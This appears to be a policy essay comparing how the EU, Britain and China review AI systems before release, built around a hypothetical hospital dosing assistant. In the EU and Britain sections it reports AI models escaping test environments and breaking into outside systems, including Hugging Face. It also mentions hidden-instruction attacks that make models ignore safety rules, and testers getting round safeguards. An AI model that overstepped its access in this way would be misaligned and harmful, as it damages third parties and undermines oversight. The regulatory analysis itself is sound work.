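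Many developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, but it has the same legal duties as the rest.

### The first use of the powers

The duties on models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In a letter, researchers and campaign groups urged it to start early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

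The AI Office sent its first formal questions within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

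By then the Commission also had a specific problem to look into. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a testing partner's configuration error had given Claude real internet access.

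On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order. He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). If its tests differ from the developers', they would provide the kind of independent second check that Landau defended.

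On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The duty to report helps little when the developer has not noticed an incident.

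Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, wrote in October, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but formal proceedings had not begun. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

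The companies have a plausible legal defence. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that it does not cover models still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as replying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

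That answer is hard to find in the wording, which is about whether the model is on the market and does not mention escapes. The Commission has two better arguments. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a real company is in the real world, even if nobody planned the test that way. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that arise from development, which makes little sense if development is wholly exempt. If the courts reject both arguments, the Act will not cover the stage at which these models attacked other companies' systems. A review that begins on release would then miss some of the risk, however well the Commission carried it out.

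### The two lists of products

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can serve a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. It can also be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Section A now contains eleven laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act's requirements apply to these products and become part of the usual assessment procedure for each one, so the manufacturer doesn't make a separate AI application.

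A notified body usually assesses most medical software. European device law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check, so software that suggests doses would normally need this assessment. From August 2028 the notified body would also have to check whether the hospital assistant is accurate and secure, whether its maker used suitable data and whether a doctor can properly oversee it. Because one body examines both sets of requirements, it is unlikely to miss a question about the doses by assuming that another reviewer will cover it.

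Section B covers aircraft, cars, trains and, since the Omnibus, machinery. Almost none of the Act applies to high-risk AI in these products. The Act still determines which systems are high-risk, and it has a new rule on real-world testing. The Commission must also take the AI requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. For aircraft, the aviation authority would then apply the requirements as part of aviation law.

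This exclusion clause is much narrower than the FAA's old rule on satellites, because it covers the AI system in the product but not the model underneath. If a carmaker builds a driving system on a frontier model, most of the Act does not apply to the driving system, but the AI Office still supervises the model's developer.

### When the sector rules come late

The European Parliament and Council say in the Omnibus's preamble that Section B laws will incorporate the AI requirements "in due course". For aircraft, the law sets no date and provides only that the requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain aviation rules.

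Suppose an aircraft maker seeks approval for a machine-learning system that helps pilots land, and the Commission has not yet written those rules. The aviation authority, which has long experience with flight software, would still have to find the aircraft safe. It could probably ask whether the training data included enough landings on snow, but the AI Act would not oblige it to. The lack of a clear duty to ask would leave a gap.

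The legislators were more careful about machinery. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act and provide a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in regulated products begin. According to the preamble, this date is meant "to avoid a legal gap".

The Commission can still miss the deadline. It has to make the change through a delegated act, a rule that the Parliament or the Council can block within two months, and either can extend that period by another two. To be safe, the Commission would need to finish by about the beginning of April 2028. If it is late, the AI Act's requirements still do not apply to the machines in the meantime.

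Delay has the opposite effect in Section A. A new provision, Article 2(13), allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection. Until it does, manufacturers must plan to meet both sets of requirements.

| Rules the Commission has to write | Deadline | If they are late |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on duplicate requirements for Section A products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Manufacturers must meet both sets of requirements |
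| AI requirements for machinery | 2 August 2028 | Only the existing machinery rules apply |
| AI requirements for aircraft | None | Only the existing aviation rules apply |

A late rule causes duplication in Section A and possibly a gap in Section B. Duplication annoys manufacturers, who will probably remind the Commission of its deadline. Few people have a similar reason to complain about a gap until something goes wrong.

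The Omnibus also postponed the rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, according to *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL. Legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Enforcing requirements that nobody could test would have achieved little, but the delay leaves patients and workers without the AI-specific checks for another year or more.

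Some products will avoid those checks for longer. A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a medical device in July 2028 can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the AI system's design. Replacing the underlying model with a new version might well be a significant change, but the Omnibus does not specify this. The company that wants to make the change will usually be the first to judge whether it is significant, as with updates to American devices.

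### Two hospital assistants on one model

Suppose two companies sell AI assistants for hospitals that suggest doses, and both assistants run on the same frontier model. The first company developed the model, and the second pays for access to it.

Under the original Act, the two products could have had different supervisors. SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) reproduces the old rule, which gave the AI Office power over any AI system whose provider had also developed the underlying model, with no exception for medical products. The AI Office would therefore have supervised the first assistant's compliance with the AI Act, while a national authority would have supervised the second's.

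The Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems, and extended this role to cases where one company in a group makes the model and another makes the system. But it also took several kinds of system away from the Office, including AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, and everything related to products in Annex I. National authorities now supervise both hospital assistants.

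| | Assistant from the model's developer | Assistant from another company |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of the model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Reviewer of the doses before sale | Notified body | Notified body |
| Supervisor of the assistant under the original AI Act | AI Office | National authority |
| Supervisor of the assistant since the Omnibus | National authority | National authority |
| Maker's source of information about the model | Its own staff and tests | The developer's documents and a contract |
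| Supervisor of a separate letter-drafting tool | AI Office | National authority |

The new arrangement seems better for patients because two products that pose the same danger now have the same kind of supervisor, one that can draw on medical expertise. The AI Office knows more about the model, but it has no particular knowledge of kidney function or chemotherapy. However, no single authority now supervises the first company's model and medical product together, even though the company develops them together.

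The last row shows that the old difference remains outside regulated products. A tool that only drafts discharge letters is probably not a medical device. If the model's developer sells it, the AI Office supervises it, and if anyone else sells it, a national authority does. It is less clear who supervises a single assistant from the developer that handles both letters and doses. The exception covers AI systems "related to" Annex I products, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the letters are related to the doses.

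The same rule puts the developer's own general chatbot under the AI Office. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in instructions, advertisements and technical documents. As in the United States, a chatbot sold without medical claims can therefore usually avoid the medical procedure.

Because the AI Office has exclusive power over some systems, other authorities need a way to alert it to problems. A national authority that suspects one of these systems breaks the rules can ask the office to investigate. The office has four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. The Omnibus does not specify what happens if the office fails to answer, and the national authority cannot simply take over the case. If the office is understaffed, a product that a national authority has already identified as dangerous could therefore stay on the market.

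The AI Office also has one real task before release, the pre-sale assessment of high-risk systems under its supervision that need an outside assessment. Regulated products are excluded, and the only Annex III systems that may currently need such an assessment are biometric ones, such as remote face recognition. Even for those, the Commission must have notified bodies do the tests on its behalf.

### What the developer has to pass on

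McDermid and colleagues wanted evidence about a model to form part of the safety case for each product built on it. The second hospital company needs that evidence more than the first, because it doesn't employ the engineers who trained the model and can't easily ask them. The AI Act helps the second company in two ways.

The developer must give basic documentation to companies that build on its model. For high-risk products, Article 25(4) also requires the developer and the manufacturer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the manufacturer needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus made a breach of this rule punishable by a fine. Developers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

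For medical devices, the duty to make this agreement does not begin until August 2028. The duty will give manufacturers a stronger position than American manufacturers have. But the manufacturer and the developer must still work out what is "necessary", and the developer will usually have better lawyers. The developer can also refuse to supply medical companies at all.

A related rule applies when a company turns another provider's finished AI system into a high-risk one, for example by selling a general assistant for use in choosing doses. The original provider must then share documentation, describe the system's known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing, all of which a medical reviewer would want. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system may not be changed into a high-risk one, and a cautious provider has good reason to include that in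 its terms.

The Act also lets a national authority investigating a high-risk product ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model that the authority cannot get itself. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This would help an authority looking into a series of wrong doses, but a notified body examining the product before sale has no right to make such a request and depends on the manufacturer's file.

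### The dispute over double regulation

Negotiators had expected to agree on the Omnibus in late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreements over Annex I delayed a deal. Moving a law from Section A to Section B of that annex means that manufacturers have to comply only with the product law they already follow, rather than directly with the AI Act.

Industry supports Section B mostly because it would avoid duplicate work. A medical device maker already has to analyse risks, keep technical files and run a quality system. The AI Act requires all three again, in different words and with a focus on different faults. The company may have to wait for two sets of standards, and it needs a notified body qualified under both the AI Act and medical device law. The burden is greatest for small companies because they have fewer people to read the rules.

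The legislators accepted part of this complaint. They wrote that delays in setting up standards and authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected", and that the machinery law and the AI Act might overlap. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), did not amend the machinery law, but the final text moved machinery to Section B.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. The Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to revise the device rules would have moved them to Section B as well, so the question is not settled. For now, the compromise in Article 2(13) applies to them. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the compromise also covers toys, lifts and watercraft.

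It is not obvious why machines and medical devices should be treated differently. The preamble refers to "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" but does not explain it. Both kinds of product can seriously harm people, for example if an industrial robot crushes someone or an insulin pump delivers an overdose, and manufacturers in both industries had safety procedures long before the AI Act.

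The case for keeping products in Section A is that the AI Act and product laws cover different faults. According to the preamble, the AI Act deals with bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency, and complements product laws without duplicating them. For example, a device can pass a conventional safety test on average while working badly for a particular group. If the sector rules don't require a check for this problem, moving the device to Section B removes that check from the review.

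This argument is strongest while the sector rules remain unwritten. Once the machinery law contains equivalent requirements, it should matter little to a factory worker which law they appear in. Enforcement might even improve, since machinery inspectors know how accidents happen.

Another concern is whether notified bodies will be ready. To assess AI in a Section A product, they will eventually need a designation under the AI Act as well as the one they hold under the product law. The Omnibus sorts designations by product and by technology, so a body assessing the hospital assistant might need one code for medical devices and another for generative AI. A laboratory with decades of experience in infusion pumps may not employ anyone who can test a language model.

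To reduce duplicate work, the Omnibus lets testing bodies make a single application for both designations where the product law provides for one. It also lets bodies that already have a product designation assess AI before they receive the AI designation, if the product designation procedure checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for the AI designation by late January 2028.

The article sets a date by which notified bodies must apply, but the preamble says their interim power should last only 18 months. Under that limit, the power would expire about six months before the AI requirements for medical devices begin. The article should prevail, since a preamble cannot override it, but a notified body deciding whether to hire AI specialists would probably prefer not to rely on that.

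The Omnibus alone cannot settle the dispute, because it does not estimate what double compliance costs a manufacturer or how many notified bodies could assess a generative medical product by 2028. Those two numbers would make it much easier to judge whether the requirements will mainly catch faults or mainly create a backlog.

Some products may leave the high-risk category without any change to Annex I. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* suggests that this could help makers of devices with AI features that support clinical workflows. It should not help the seller of the dosing assistant, because a failure of that product would endanger patients.

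The Commission must next decide, by August 2027, which AI Act requirements to limit for products in Section A. It will have to compare the laws one requirement at a time. Device law may well provide equal protection on risk management and quality systems, where the paperwork is most similar. It will be harder to show that an older rule about clinical performance also covers bias in a model's training data or attacks that hide instructions in a patient's notes.

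## Britain: sector regulators with powers and a testing institute without them

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Regulators for medicines, finance, communications and data apply their existing laws to AI, and most of their powers take effect once a product is in use. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government, tests frontier models before release, but it needs the developer's agreement and cannot stop a release.

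Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have remits relating to AI, but none is dedicated to it. Four public bodies might take an interest in the hospital assistant if it went on sale in Britain.

| Body | Its concern | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Wrong doses | The maker must show that the product meets device law, and an outside body checks riskier devices |
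| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Misuse of patients' data | The hospital must assess the risk, and consult the ICO if it cannot reduce a high one |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Advice that works worse for some groups | Nothing; the product needs no approval |
| AI Security Institute | The model's ability to help with weapons or hacking | The Institute may test the model if the developer agrees |

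None of these bodies checks that the others have finished, so the seller and the hospital have to do it. Nobody has authority over AI risks that the existing laws miss. Other products built on the same model would go to other regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority holds a bank responsible for how its chatbot treats customers, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers AI in social media and search engines.

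### What the Institute tests

The AI Security Institute has evaluated models since November 2023 in areas "critical to national security and public safety", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2024 it published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Working with its American counterpart, it tested o1's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but not whether o1 suggested safe doses, treated job applicants fairly or kept personal data private.

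The narrow scope is partly deliberate. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That leaves bias mainly to the equality commission, which does not approve AI products before release.

*Safety first?*, a 2024 blog post from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, argued that the British approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for new statutory powers and for tests of systems in particular settings, run with sector regulators. For the hospital assistant, such a test might use real prescribing decisions and the kinds of records doctors keep.

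### Where a test result goes

The Institute gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. This can work well. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the think tank CEPA, says the Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025.

There is also some evidence that safeguards have improved between generations of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours from one generation to the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. They could still get round the protections of every system they tested. It is hard to know how much of the improvement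 came from the Institute's advice and how much from the companies' own work.

The AI Security Institute also reports its findings to ministers. It describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe". On 29 November 2026 it wrote a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had it published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The letter briefed him on the growing risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

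The route to sector regulators is much less clear. No statute governs the Institute's work, so none obliges it to tell the medicines regulator about a fault in a model that hospitals use. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. It may well brief regulators informally, but how often and in what detail is not public. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the testers had world-class technical capacity but were disconnected from regulatory action (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)).

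Suppose the testers discover that instructions hidden in a document can make a model ignore its safety rules. They tell the developer, which fixes most cases but not all. The hospital assistant reads patients' notes, so this weakness could lead it to suggest a dangerous dose. The medicines regulator could act if it knew, but nobody has a duty to tell it, and it might not know to ask. McDermid and colleagues proposed that national AI bodies advise sector regulators about this kind of problem, and Britain already has a body with the expertise to do so.

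### Access depends on Washington as well as the developers

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but warn that its access to models has been under threat. A parliamentary committee had already raised concerns in 2024 about reports that the Institute had been unable to test some models despite developers' promises, according to Computer Weekly.

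The newer threat comes from the American government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites press reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. In a letter that month, the Institute cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. He added that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

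In July researchers warned MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access, and a day later the Commons science committee said that even allies might not provide it (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)).

A legal power to demand access would solve only part of this problem, and would help most when a developer is free to cooperate but would rather not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, counts the lack of such a power among ten gaps in British AI safety. But it notes that most of the best models come from American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could forbid a company to offer a model in Britain until the Institute had tested it, but it could not make an American company defy its own government, and a company facing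 a long delay might release the model elsewhere.

The same Commons report finds that, even when the Institute has access to a model, nothing guarantees action if its assessment differs from the company's. Developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If OpenAI had decided that the vulnerabilities in GPT-5 were acceptable, the Institute could have objected but not delayed the release.

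### Do the regulators lack powers or money?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, thinks regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or prevent the release of dangerous ones. It published a report on AI on 14 September 2026. According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, British laws apply to AI mostly when somebody deploys it, so responsibility falls on users instead of designers. The committee also found that relying on laws for particular sectors and harms leaves gaps in protection.

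The statement about release is slightly too broad. Device law requires checks before sale, and an outside body can refuse to certify a risky medical product. But Britain's rules have long put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where the maker declares that its own product complies. The committee's description better fits fields such as recruitment, which has no equivalent of the medicines regulator. The ICO and the equality commission can enforce their own laws against an employer, but neither has to examine a tool for screening applicants before the employer uses it.

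Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, describe one of the committee's examples, in which AI monitoring of a workplace leads to unfounded disciplinary action. Workers who do not know that AI influenced the decision will find it hard to challenge, and a regulator that depends on complaints may never hear about it.

The regulators put more emphasis on money. Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom, the ICO and the equality commission warned the committee in evidence in February 2026 that legal powers alone would not be enough. The ICO told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026)). Public bodies usually want larger budgets, and the ICO was defending the law it enforces. Still, a new power to test models would be of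 little use to a regulator that could not afford staff able to do the testing.

The Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Much of the state's expertise in testing frontier models is therefore in a body that cannot give orders.

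The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 showed the limits of this division. The ICO said it was aware of the incidents and was "monitoring developments closely" (ITPro's *Reports*). As a data regulator, it can act on a break-in only so far as personal data is involved. The Institute tests for hacking ability, but it has no legal power or duty to do so before every release. Hacking ability is therefore a gap as defined here, even though Britain may test for it more expertly than almost any other country.

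### What the regulators' forum has delivered

The main standing arrangement for coordination is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The competition, data and communications regulators founded it in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum has no legal powers of its own.

Its most practical service for AI companies was the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that opened in April 2024. A company could send the hub a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators and get a single, informal answer for free. The hub also published summaries of its answers for others to use.

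That saves companies from asking several offices the same question and perhaps receiving conflicting replies. It does much less to close gaps, because the hub did not test or approve products and answered only the questions that companies chose to ask. A question from the maker of the hospital assistant about both doses and patient data would not have qualified, because the data regulator belonged to the forum but the medicines regulator did not. The Institute was outside the forum too, so the hub offered no formal route for its test results.

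More than five years after the forum began, Computer Weekly's report on the February hearing still listed closer cooperation between regulators among Britain's needs.

### The case for regulating uses

The government's main argument is that the risk of an AI system depends on what people use it for. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the Institute would receive statutory powers, the minister replied in writing that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" by expert regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that the government was relying on the Institute, a wider industry of companies that check AI, and regulation at the point of use (Hansard).

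Relying on sector regulators has advantages. The medicines regulator knows which overdoses kill, and it doesn't have to spend time on the same model's use in a spelling checker. Existing laws also apply immediately, as the White House argued for engineered organisms in 1986. Ludlam and colleagues warn that a single regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge and impose the same rules on very different industries.

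But regulating AI by how it is used works badly for a model's knowledge of pathogens. That knowledge is the same in every product built on the model, and someone planning an attack can get it from a product other than a certified medical device. Clark's answer covered only "most" AI systems, and the governing party had promised in 2024 to regulate developers of the most powerful models.

### Three proposals for a regulator

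The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Joint Committee and the Commons business committee all want a new statutory regulator, but they would give it different jobs. According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute's version could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm.

The Joint Committee wants one body to oversee AI in every sector, and high-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The new body would have authority over systems that no existing regulator covers, but its role would overlap with the medicines regulator's over the hospital assistant. Parliament would have to put one of them in the lead or write an exclusion clause narrow enough that the model itself is still overseen.

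The business committee's report of 18 November concentrates on frontier AI and divides the work by stage. Ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, the Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training and delay or ban a release. Keeping the Institute separate might help preserve its working relationship with developers, though they may become less open once its findings can lead to a ban.

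### The promised legislation

Ministers have repeatedly put off a frontier AI bill. A witness told the Joint Committee that consultation on it had slipped and that the government described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament). On 8 July 2026 Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Eight days later, when the Lords asked about AI legislation, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the Institute (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In August Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing if it seemed likely to help.

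The government may already be seeking some of these powers through another bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a commentary, reports that in October the government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If the clause works as Smith describes, the government would no longer need a developer's consent to test a model. It is less clear whether a cybersecurity law would cover tests for biological risks, or whether anyone could stop a release after a bad result.

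Downing Street's summary of the bill at the end of November mentions essential services, data centres, IT providers and the reporting of attacks, but not testing AI models. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluations. The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November, but none was publicly known by the end of the month.

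## China: mandatory filing before release, with sector approvals added

China reviews generative AI before release mainly through one body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also regulates online content. A company generally has to file with it before offering a chatbot to the public. The company also needs any permits that laws on other subjects require. The authorities can suspend a service, which Britain's AI Security Institute cannot do. But the published tests mostly concern the content of a product's answers and reveal little about what someone could do with the model.

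The filing requirement is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration and six other central regulators issued these measures in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

### Who has to file

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English translation in the online archive AGORA) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The provider of such a service must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures define neither phrase. A chatbot that discusses any topic with millions of people would seem to have both, but it is less clear whether a tool that turns floor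 plans into pictures of kitchens has either.

The Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The hospital assistant would therefore probably need no filing if only the hospital's doctors used it, even though its mistakes would still affect patients. If the hospital put the same assistant on its website, the Measures would apply. A developer can also train a frontier model and test it internally without filing, so a break-in during testing, like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, could happen before any review.

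Companies apply through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national office completes the filing. An app that only calls a model with an existing filing follows a shorter process, in which the local office registers it. According to the Cyberspace Administration's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), services already online must prominently display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

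The notice also gives the latest official count. The earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

| | End of 2025 | End of August 2026 | End of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services filed nationally | 748 | 1,112 | 1,245 |
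| Applications registered locally | 435 | 731 | 955 |

Beijing accounts for about a quarter of the national filings, with 325 by 28 October, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). ABC Color points out that the totals are not counts of models or companies. They also include only successful filings, so they do not show how many applicants failed, gave up or are still waiting.

Local registrations are growing faster than national filings. Local offices added 520 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 330 in all of 2025. Review is divided by stage, with local offices relying on the earlier national filing.

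### The test questions

The provider carries out the security assessment, and a national standard in force since November 2025 describes how to do it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026, English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
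|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

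The main tests of the model work as follows.

1. The assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering every language and medium that the service supports, and updates it at least monthly.
2. People judge the model's unfiltered answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. Software does the same for another random draw of at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
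3. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from a separate bank of things the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. The assessor draws at least 300 more from a bank of questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%.

The fourth test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The questions the chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The standard also bars companies from using a training data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

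These pass rates are averages, so a model can pass while failing every question on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only the minimum 40 on failures in sensitive services, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. A medical chatbot could get all 20 wrong and lose only two percentage points, when the standard allows it to lose ten. The refusal test has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 has the minimum 20 questions on terrorism, a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would typically score 96% and pass. An official would presumably object to such a chatbot even though it met the pass rates.

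The company may also have written the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model during training, so a good score could partly mean that the model has learned the test. Regulators and outside testers can use the same methods with their own questions, which would restore some of the independence that Landau's argument depends on. CSET adds that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

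### AI companions

On 15 July 2026 China added rules for services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that these rules supplement the 2023 Measures, so an AI girlfriend or a talking companion for the elderly must satisfy both.

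The provider must assess the service and send a report to the provincial office before launch. It must do so again after a major technical change, or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report covers training data, protection of children and the elderly, and how the provider handles users in crisis. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and must remind users of the time every two hours. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

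The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and services that answer factual questions, because these do not involve continuing emotional interaction. This distinction will be hard to apply to a general chatbot, which someone may use for spreadsheets in the morning and confide in every night, much as American patients can use a general chatbot for a diagnosis. The wording offers some protection, since a product that provides companionship should not be exempt just because it is called a work assistant.

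### A medical chatbot's approvals

Suppose a Chinese company offers the public a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. It may have to deal with five sets of requirements.

1. The company needs a national filing if it runs its own model, or a local registration if it calls one that already has a filing.
2. Older rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media have their own filing duties. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview, explain that under the synthetic-media rules both the service provider and the company supplying the technology may have to file.
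3. If the chatbot only answers questions, the companion rules do not apply. If it becomes a friendly nurse who chats with lonely patients every morning, the company must assess it again and send the provincial office a report.
4. Ten ministries issued rules on ethics reviews in spring 2026, as 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, report. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work affecting behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review.
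5. The 2023 Measures require the company to obtain any permit that other laws demand. A chatbot that diagnoses diseases could count as a medical device, which a separate regulator oversees.

The fifth requirement works differently for news, publishing, film, television and artistic creation, where the Measures require providers to follow any special rules the state has made. The Measures do not mention health, so a medical product falls under the general clause on permits.

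Several of these reviews overlap. The main filing and the companion rules both cover training data and forbidden content, and the same administration handles both, so it could in principle reuse the evidence. The security assessment and the medical regulator might also both examine the accuracy of medical answers, but this overlap involves little duplication, because a few dozen questions in a bank of 2,000 are no substitute for clinical evidence.

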